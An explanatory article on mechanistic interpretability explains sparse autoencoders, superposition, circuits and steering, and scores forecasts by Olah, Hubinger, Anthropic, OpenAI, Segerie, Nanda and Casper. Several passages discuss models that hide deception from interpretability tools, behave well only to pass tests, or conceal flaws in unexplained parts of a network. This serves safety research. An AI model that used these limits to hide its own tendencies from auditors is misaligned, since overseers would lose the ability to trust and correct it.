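# How well predictions about progress in AI interpretability have held up

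## What interpretability research tries to do

Interpretability research studies how neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems, arrive at their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of its appeal is safety, because people who understood a model's inner workings might find a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, before the model did any harm. Since about 2019, researchers and AI companies have made many predictions about how soon people will be able to understand models this way and what that will be useful for. These predictions are hard to score without some technical background, partly because "understanding a neural network" can mean several different achievements.

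### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers (the weights), adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each total and passes the new list on. A common rule is ReLU, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. The list a layer produces for a given input is the activation at that layer, and in the simplest case each entry belongs to one neuron. A language model repeats this process for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the last layer's numbers give the probabilities for the next token.

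Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts billions of them so that the model's predictions get slightly better each time. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah. Engineers know the training procedure in full, but they don't choose the weights by hand, and the procedure doesn't record what any particular weight is for.

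Researchers can record every neuron in a model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out. The difficulty is that individual neurons, the obvious unit to study, often have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers use to fetch web pages) and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from seeing it activate.

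### Features and superposition

Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts. With two neurons, every activation is a point on a sheet of paper, and a feature is an arrow on the sheet. The arrow may point along one neuron's axis, but it may also point diagonally, in which case both neurons help represent the concept.

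Diagonal arrows let a layer represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs three concepts: the text is in French, it mentions a dog, and it is computer code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the geometry of such a case, with three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. French could be (1, 0), dog (−0.5, 0.87) and code (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are present, the layer's activation is the sum of their arrows. To recover a concept, a later layer multiplies the activation by that concept's arrow, entry by entry, sums the products and applies ReLU.

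| Concepts present | Activation | Match with French, dog, code | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single concept can be recovered perfectly, but when two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and no method could distinguish the resulting activation from one with no concepts present. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so it looks muddled to anyone who studies it alone.

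Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has neurons. It is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features then rarely interfere with one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to do this in training. In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger layers can store far more features, since the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of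 neurons.

Superposition has been demonstrated in toy networks, but researchers dispute how far it carries over to large models. A muddled neuron does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training would favour the muddled neuron although nothing is in superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes much further and argues that the field misread its classic evidence. After ordinary improvements to the architecture of an old image model, with no change in its size or training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty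 of Interpretability*, a sympathetic reply by testingthewaters (2026), notes that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's techniques apply to the unpublished architectures of the leading laboratories. Most of the forecasts of the past few years took superposition for granted.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a network does mix its concepts, someone has to unmix them without knowing in advance what they are. Dictionary learning attempts this by splitting each activation into a few active features drawn from a large learned list. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version like this:

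$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is one activation from the model under study. The first line, the encoder, subtracts an offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, multiplies by a table of weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a second offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ and applies ReLU. The result is $z$, usually a much longer list than $x$, with one entry for each candidate feature. In a well-trained SAE, nearly all the entries are zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the arrow for one feature. The decoder scales these arrows by the entries of $z$, adds them up and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back. Its output $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$.

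The third line is the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which training minimizes. Its first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Its second term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the entries of $z$ multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

The dog example shows why the penalty matters. The activation (−0.5, 0.87) is one unit of the dog arrow, so a dictionary that contains that arrow rebuilds it with a single entry of 1. A dictionary whose arrows run along the neuron axes needs two entries, 0.5 and 0.87, which sum to 1.37. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so their reconstruction error is the same, but the penalty favours the dictionary with the dog arrow because its entries have the smaller sum.

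SAEs have many variants. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each entry's penalty by the length of its arrow, because an SAE could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the entries of $z$ and lengthening the arrows to match. Gao and colleagues' preferred version has no penalty. Its encoder instead keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero.

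People or other AI models label each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most, since these formulas include no measure of meaning. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability, and extreme sparsity does not guarantee it. An infinitely wide autoencoder with one active entry at a time could, as Gao and colleagues note, reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no structure worth studying, because it would have a separate entry for each activation.

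A more recent method replaces the dictionary of features with written descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written description and another copy to turn the description back into the activation. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers have to use other means to check whether the descriptions are true.

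### Circuits, probes and steering

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. In their reconstruction, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", raised the probability of Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on California features, found using a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step. There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the intermediate step doesn't fully explain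 even this one answer.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property chosen in advance. It computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no datasets on properties such as sentiment and fitted a tiny probe to each SAE feature to check whether their SAEs had learned familiar concepts.

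A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and it can miss information that is there. Shi and colleagues describe a network that stores two rare concepts in a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. However rare the concepts are, the best linear readout recovers only half the variation in each, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of some direction $v$ to the model's activation, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, and observe what changes. A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the concept that $v$ represents. In the best-known case, "Golden Gate Claude", Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Amodei recounts that the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Unlike a probe, steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but it does not establish what the direction does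 when researchers leave the activations unchanged.

### Four things a forecast might promise

With these tools in view, the claim that researchers will soon understand neural networks could mean any of the following.

1. Finding features: researchers can pick out directions in a model that match recognisable concepts.
2. Explaining one behaviour: they can trace the computation behind a particular kind of output and confirm it by intervening.
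3. Explaining a whole model: they can account for all, or nearly all, of what the network computes.
4. Certifying a model: they can establish that it has no dangerous flaw.

Features alone do not explain behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against overinterpreting them, since a model may represent the concept of lying without lying. For example, an honest model should have an active feature for lying when it summarises a detective novel whose characters lie.

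To explain a model's behavior, researchers need to know how its features interact as well as which features it has. In a small experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced part of the cause to the model's attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Features for harm and refusal interacted there and drew attention away from the correct option. Negative steering on one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

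That result covers one behaviour in one question format, and doesn't show how the same model writes code or flatters a user. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Amodei, researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Even a complete list of features would not fully explain how a model works. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that dictionary learning splits up the activations, while the mechanisms lie largely in the weights that turn one activation into the next. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully understanding those mechanisms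 was for years the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team.

Even a complete explanation of a model would probably not be enough to certify it as safe, though it would help enormously. Programmers can read every line of an open-source program, and they still discover security holes in it years after release. To certify a model, someone must decide what would count as dangerous and then rule it out, even on inputs that nobody has tried. Today's partial explanations fall much further short of this. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their method searched a model and found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence of safety, because there was a significant chance that the method had missed one.

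Certification also comes in degrees. Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. This goes well beyond finding features or tracing single behaviours, but it is not a guarantee. It may not require explaining the whole model, since a scan could in principle detect most serious flaws while much of the network remained unexplained.

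## What laboratories and researchers said would happen

The best-known statements about the future of interpretability are a mixture of forecasts, goals and hopes. Someone who makes a forecast claims that something will happen, while someone who sets a goal commits only to trying, and someone who expresses a hope commits to very little. The distinction affects how these statements should be scored, because a laboratory that misses an ambitious goal has not necessarily made a wrong prediction.

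### Early claims, 2019 to 2022

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, was probably the most influential early optimist. The fullest record of what he expected is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, published on 1 November 2019 after many exchanges with Olah. Hubinger warned readers that it was his own interpretation.

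According to Hubinger, Olah believed that people could in principle explain an entire neural network by turning it into faithful code that humans can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system.

Olah also predicted how the difficulty of interpretation would change as models improved. He thought very simple models are easy to interpret, while somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and form confused versions instead. Beyond that point, he thought, models become easier to interpret again. As an example, he said the image model InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, which was older and less advanced. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien. Testing this forecast would require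 a measure of interpretability that works across very different models, and Hubinger's account doesn't include one.

Olah's main hope for safety was that developers would audit a model before releasing it and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. His team measured progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. Another then has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that skill at this game would carry over to real safety problems, at least in models that weren't actively trying to fool the tools. He also thought impressive results should come fairly easily over the next few years, since so many of the easy problems were still untouched.

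In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims that they called deliberately speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- The weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

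The paper gives no dates for its claims, but it is unusually clear about how to disprove a claim about a particular circuit. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In InceptionV1, the researchers found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles and worked out how earlier layers drive them. They then set all the weights by hand from their description, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, mostly that a couple of simple features had turned up in several image models.

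*Zoom In* is much vaguer about how much of a network people would eventually understand. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers might break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits. They saw neurons with several unrelated meanings as the main obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. They hoped either to "unfold" such networks into clean features, which is roughly what dictionary learning later attempted, or to train networks that didn't mix concepts.

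Hubinger set out a route to the end of the problem in June 2022. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, he arranged the field's tasks in eight levels:

- At level 1, researchers can take most trained models and understand most of their main parts. At level 2, they also understand why training produced those parts. At level 3, their tools stay accurate even when someone trains a model to look good on them.
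- Levels 4, 5 and 6 repeat these three abilities for claims about an entire model, such as whether it contains a particular algorithm anywhere. They assume that the model isn't trying to hide anything.
- At level 7, researchers can detect deception in a model that is trying to hide it, and at level 8 they can train the deception away.

Hubinger pointed out that tools from levels 4 and 5 work only on models that aren't deceptive, but a developer with no better tools can't tell whether a model is deceptive. He thought developers might avoid this problem by using level 6 tools to train away some precondition of deception, such as planning far ahead, before any deception appeared. This works only if deception requires that precondition.

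He was optimistic about the lowest level, where he saw scale as the only obstacle and thought it was tractable. He called progress on level 3 "essentially nonexistent". He described what success would look like at every level but gave no dates. He conceded that it was "very unclear" what he meant by a level being really solved, since he expected researchers to solve pieces of several levels at once.

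### Company plans from 2023

The companies' first major statements on interpretability vary widely in how much they promise. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) describes mechanistic interpretability as a "big, risky bet". The company hoped that reverse-engineering models might eventually allow something like a code review, in which auditors either find what is unsafe in a model or provide strong guarantees that it is safe. It particularly wanted to recognise models that behave well only to pass their tests, and thought this would be nearly impossible by other means.

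Anthropic never predicted success. It set no deadline, called the problem very difficult and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising. An Anthropic employee added in an online discussion of the document that the effort might very well not succeed in time to matter. These reservations make the statement nearly impossible to falsify, though it is fair to hold the company to the size of its ambition.

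OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment means getting AI systems to follow human intent, and the team set itself a four-year deadline to solve the core technical problems of doing this for systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

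The plan was to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, check that it was trustworthy, and have it do most of the remaining research. As part of the check, automated interpretability tools would search the system's internals for problems while other tools searched for problematic behaviour. The team would then deliberately train some misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst cases.

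In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), recorded the same month, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. He said the interpretability had to be automated because researchers needed to capture the details of individual neurons across an entire model, and people couldn't do both by hand. In a paper earlier that year, he and his colleagues used GPT-4 to write a description of what activates each neuron in a much smaller model. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity.

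In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI gave a test for whether the four-year goal had been met. A solution would include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. But OpenAI didn't say how to establish what the community thinks or how much dissent would be acceptable.

Although interpretability was part of the plan, Leike told Filan that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, and that there was a good chance of solving alignment by studying behaviour alone. He said the field had no decisive results on language models so far. He would be impressed, for example, if researchers studied a reward model (the network that scores a chatbot's answers during training) of about GPT-4's size and learned something about it that nobody knew before, ideally that it was encouraging some bad behaviour. He thought this was doable. It is one of the most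 testable claims from this period, although he gave no date for it.

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Goldman (2024) reported that it would become part of the company's broader research. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about 25 people remained at that point. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it never received anything close to the promised computing power and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By August, Steven Bills and Jeffrey Wu, who had both worked on the automated interpretability paper, had also left OpenAI (Fortune, 2024).

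Even the numerical pledge of computing power was hard to score. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate it. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until a large final instalment. The deadline for the goal itself is mid-2027. If that passes without a solution, it will be weak evidence that the researchers misjudged the science, because OpenAI never ran the project they had described. It will be better evidence about how much weight to give a company's research pledges.

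Olah made a narrower claim in October 2023, when Anthropic published its first major results with sparse autoencoders. He said that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem. Unlike a scientific obstacle, which may have no solution, an engineering problem should be solvable with money, computing power and careful work, though not necessarily soon. Olah did not say what would change his mind, but the claim would look doubtful if much larger dictionaries kept missing a good part of what models compute. Lee Sharkey, another researcher in the field, took a similar view in his *Sparsify* agenda, published in April 2024. He saw a fairly clear path to interpretability that would be useful for safety, and described what he thought the field could achieve in the next two years or more.

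### Amodei's goal and Amodei's bet

In the most often quoted statement, from April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he also wrote that he would "bet strongly" that the field, on its current trajectory, would produce an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). By this he meant a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems.

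Anthropic was working towards the goal, whereas the bet was its chief executive's prediction. It would be odd to aim for 2027 and bet on the 2030s for the same achievement, so either the goal is an easier milestone on the way to the MRI, or it is a stretch target that Amodei expected Anthropic to miss. The text fits both readings. He was clearly worried about time, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

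*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites Amodei's essay for the statement that AI companies project it could take 5–10 years to reliably understand model internals. The memo presents one executive's bet as an industry projection. It also changes the predicted achievement from diagnosing models' problems to understanding their internals, although diagnosis can be possible without full understanding.

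The goal is only seven words and a year, but almost every word needs interpreting.

"Reliably" must refer to two error rates: how often a method misses flawed models and how often it flags models that are fine. Suppose that a developer scans 100 models, ten of which have a serious flaw. A scan that catches nine of the ten sounds reliable, but if it also flags 10% of the other 90, half of its 18 alarms are false. That might be acceptable for a first screening, but much less so for a decision to scrap a model. A reliable method should also give similar results when different teams use it on different models.

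Detecting a problem is less demanding than explaining or fixing it, but "detect" could mean either confirming a flaw that investigators already suspect or finding one that nobody has told them to look for. A scan would be a general safety check only if it could do the second. Because the subject of the sentence is "interpretability", the tools for reading a model's internals also have to contribute to the detection. They add nothing if investigators could have found the flaw just as easily by talking to the model.

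"Most" is the hardest word to check, because doing so requires knowing the total number of problems. Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a commercial model, and a scan is supposed to find the unknown ones. Researchers can get around this by planting flaws themselves, so that they know the total, but flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find. It also matters whether all problems count equally. If they do, a method that detects eight minor weaknesses but misses two tendencies to deceive, which are more serious, has still found most of the problems.

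Amodei's description of a "brain scan" is the best guide to what "model problems" means. The scan would cover tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that let users trick a model into ignoring its rules, and the model's general cognitive strengths and weaknesses. He wanted to run the scan on state-of-the-art models, so success on a small research model would not be enough.

Strictly, the deadline "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, though many people would also accept any time up to the end of that year. In early December 2026, that leaves less than four weeks on the strict reading and almost 13 months on the loose one.

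A fair test would therefore give investigators several frontier models with a range of serious flaws, some planted and some already found by other researchers using other methods. The investigators wouldn't know what the flaws were. To pass, they would have to use the models' internals to find more than half of the flaws, including more than half of the most dangerous kinds, with a false alarm rate they had fixed in advance. Other teams would have to get similar results, and teams without access to the internals would have to do clearly worse. Anthropic didn't commit to any of these conditions, and some, such as the comparison with outside teams, go beyond the literal wording of the goal. But without them, it's hard to see why meeting the goal would matter.

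### What the sceptics expected

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the best-known attack on the field. He argued that, for nearly any practical purpose, people would probably do better without interpretability. He thought that using it to audit models for deception was out of reach, and that it would not be a good way to predict what future systems would do. He also doubted that researchers could ever list all of a model's features.

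Segerie later graded each claim in the essay, which hardly anyone on either side has done. He was more than 90% confident that he had been right about predicting future systems. He rated his central claim, that other methods would serve better, as "unsure", meaning 30 to 70% confidence. He still thought it was basically right, because he couldn't name one mechanistic technique that beat the usual methods at a practical task on a realistic model, but he wasn't confident that this would last. He now thought the phrase "out of reach" was a little too strong, and preferred to say that auditing for deception was much simpler without interpretability.

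He had been too pessimistic elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders worked better than he had expected, and he admitted he had been overconfident in his claims about listing features. He still doubted that such lists could show a model to be safe, partly because a reconstruction that captures only 65% of the variation in a model's activations would make a very poor copy of the model. He had also predicted that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish, and he now gave that prediction less than a 10% chance of having been right. He was assessing his own predictions, but he did so candidly, and his assessments show that sceptics also made claims that could turn out to be wrong.

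In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the bottom-up approach to interpretability, arguing that modern AI models are probably too complex to reduce to neat mechanisms.

Neel Nanda's scepticism carries particular weight because he leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and used to believe the argument he criticised in May 2025. According to that argument, a deceptive model can easily produce whatever words people want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder, so only interpretability can provide a highly reliable check. Nanda agreed that a model's words are easy to fake, but objected that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability also fails. He noted that superposition is still a problem and that the best tools have built-in errors. It's also extremely hard to prove that something is absent, because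 even if researchers understand 99% of a model and see no deception, it could be in the remaining 1%.

To get around the last problem, one reader suggested that researchers who understand 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another reader agreed in principle, but replied that existing explanations captured only about 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Nanda disagreed with the suggestion under the current meaning of "understanding", because unwanted content could still be hidden in the part that researchers kept. He said he might agree under a stricter definition.

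He concluded that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. By highly reliable he meant perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He wasn't very confident about this, and he made a large exception for breakthroughs, especially by AI systems doing the research themselves. In the meantime he wanted developers to use interpretability as one imperfect layer of defence among several.

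Amodei could meet his goal without refuting Nanda, because a method that finds 70% of serious flaws would detect most of them but still fall far short of 99.9%. Their predictions conflict directly only if the "reliable" diagnosis in Amodei's longer bet means near certainty, and he never said whether it does.

### Which statements can be scored

The table gives the tests that the authors themselves supplied.

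| Source and date | Claim | Kind | Deadline | Test given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah, according to Hubinger, November 2019 | Better models are easier to interpret, up to about human level | Forecast | None | None |
| Olah and colleagues, March 2020 | People can understand features and circuits, and similar ones form in different models | Hypothesis | None | Predict what editing a circuit's weights will do |
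| Hubinger, June 2022 | The field has eight levels to solve, and the later ones depend on earlier ones | Forecast | None | A description of success at each level, with no thresholds |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Auditors may eventually be able to review a model like code | Hope | None | None |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Goal | Mid-2027 | Convince the machine learning and safety community |
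| Leike, interviewed by Filan, July 2023 | Interpretability can reveal something new about a large reward model | Forecast | None | A new finding about a reward model of about GPT-4's size |
| Segerie, August 2023 | Auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach | Forecast | None | None |
| Olah, October 2023 | Superposition is now mainly an engineering problem | Judgement | None | None |
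| Amodei, April 2025 | Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems | Goal | 2027 | None |
| Amodei, April 2025 | Interpretability becomes an "MRI" for even very advanced AI | Forecast | 2030 to 2035 | None |
| Nanda, May 2025 | Neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will make highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence | Forecast | None | Perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe |

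At most two of these eleven statements have a resolution criterion, an observable test of whether they came true. They are the prediction in *Zoom In* about edited weights and Leike's remark about reward models, and neither has a deadline. Three other statements have deadlines, but readers must judge for themselves whether they came true. For example, if a team finds six of ten planted flaws in a frontier model next autumn, Anthropic will have met Amodei's goal on one reading of his sentence and missed it on several others.

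## Forecasts with numbers: scored predictions, markets and surveys

A forecast with a probability shows how confident the forecaster was, and anyone can score it later. Few people have made such forecasts about interpretability. One of the most detailed sets comes from Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who has worked on interpretability and often criticised it.

### Casper's ten predictions

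On 5 May 2024, Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on SAEs might do and gave each a probability. The paper, Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and Casper graded his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024).

| | What the paper would do | Probability | Happened? | Points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people look at what activates SAE features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
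| 2 | Steer the model with a few hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 4 | Fine-tune the model through its SAE features and beat standard cheap methods | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | Show that a model run through its SAE does badly on inputs unlike the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
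| 6 | Find and manually fix a harmful behaviour that was represented in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 7 | Find and manually fix a new bug that wasn't represented there | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | Use an SAE to flag abnormal inputs without having seen examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 9 | Train the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
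| 10 | Edit arbitrary behaviours, not just hand-picked ones | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| | Total | 374% | 3 | −0.74 | 0.2226 |

The first three were easy predictions because other researchers had already done all three. Casper pointed out that none of them would show that SAEs could compete with other methods. Most of the remaining seven would have been evidence of practical value. Item 5, for instance, might lead to a way of removing dangerous abilities that a developer didn't know about, because a model forced to work through its SAE might lose them.

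Everything Casper had considered more likely than not happened, and none of his other predictions came true. He still concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations. He praised its experiments but complained that it relied on illustrative examples and never compared SAEs with other methods for the same tasks. He also began to suspect Anthropic of "safety washing", or presenting research as more useful for safety than it is.

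### What his two possible scores measure

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it didn't do, where *p* was the probability he had given it. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points, and the seven failures together subtracted 1 point, for a total of −0.74.

There is a simpler way to get the same number. Let $o_i$ be 1 if item $i$ happened and 0 if it didn't. Then each item contributes $o_i - p_i$, and the total is

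$$S = \sum_i o_i - \sum_i p_i = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74.$$

The probabilities add up to 3.74, the number of items Casper should have expected to happen. His score is the actual number of successes minus this expected number. It measures whether the paper beat his expectations, but it is a poor measure of his forecasting skill. Someone who gave all ten items the same 37.4% chance would also have scored −0.74, with no idea which ones would happen.

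The usual way to grade a forecaster is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2 = \frac{0.2226}{10} \approx 0.022.$$

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Casper's score of 0.022 is excellent. Someone who said 37.4% every time would have scored 0.215.

Casper could forecast well and still be disappointed because he gave low probabilities to the results he most wanted to see. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the things they call 20% likely come true, even if they hoped all of them would. The Brier score measures only how close the forecasts were to the outcomes, so Casper's good score is no evidence that interpretability was going well.

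His negative score isn't strong evidence that it was going badly, either. Casper's probabilities for the last seven items add up to 100%, so he expected one success among them, and there were none. If the items were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance of no successes. The total score would typically fall about one point either side of zero, so −0.74 is an ordinary result. The items probably weren't independent, because a team that had solved one of these problems might well have solved another, and that makes having no successes even less surprising.

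The sign of the score also depends on one judgement, whether the paper satisfied item 6. One reader asked whether the paper's steering experiments were a practical use of SAEs. Casper replied that the researchers had chosen behaviours that suited their method and hadn't compared it with any alternative, so the experiments didn't satisfy item 6 or item 10. His original wording for item 6 required only finding and fixing a harmful behaviour. He put the requirement to compete with other methods in his explanation, as a condition for the result to be useful. A judge who accepted item 6 would have given the paper +0.26, and Casper's Brier score would have risen to 0.072, which is still very good.

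Ten predictions about one paper can't establish that anyone is well calibrated. Casper's own probabilities implied only about a 25% chance that all ten items would turn out the way he thought more likely, again assuming independence, so he was either lucky or slightly too cautious. He also acknowledged that some of his earlier predictions about mechanistic interpretability had been wrong.

### The second list

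Later in 2024, Casper made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Each required the researchers to show that SAEs, or another form of dictionary learning, could compete with suitable baselines.

| What the next paper would do, competitively with other methods | Probability |
|---|---|
| Find and manually fix a harmful behaviour that was represented in the SAE's training data | 60% |
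| Find new inputs that make the model misbehave | 20% |
| Detect anomalies | 20% |
| Find and manually fix a harmful behaviour that clearly wasn't represented in that data | 15% |
| Fine-tune the model through small changes to its SAE features | 15% |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model | 15% |
| Attack the model through its SAE features, or train it to resist such attacks | 10% |
| Make the model resist harmful behaviours that weren't represented in the SAE's training data | 10% |

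Casper had become more optimistic, despite his disappointment in May. He raised his probability for fixing a harmful behaviour represented in the training data from 25% to 60%, and for arbitrary edits from 5% to 15%. Part of the increase may be because three companies could now supply the paper. But he also thought mechanistic interpretability might be about to become useful, and cited recent work by other researchers, including a method that removed a known gender bias from a small model.

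A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" was a fragile criterion for Casper's test, because it depended on how researchers happened to divide up their work. The commenter argued that the team would probably publish good results on any one of the eight tasks straight away instead of waiting for more. It might also publish a negative result or a paper unrelated to practical uses. The commenter thought the probabilities should add up to well under 100%, and recommended predicting what would happen by a fixed date.

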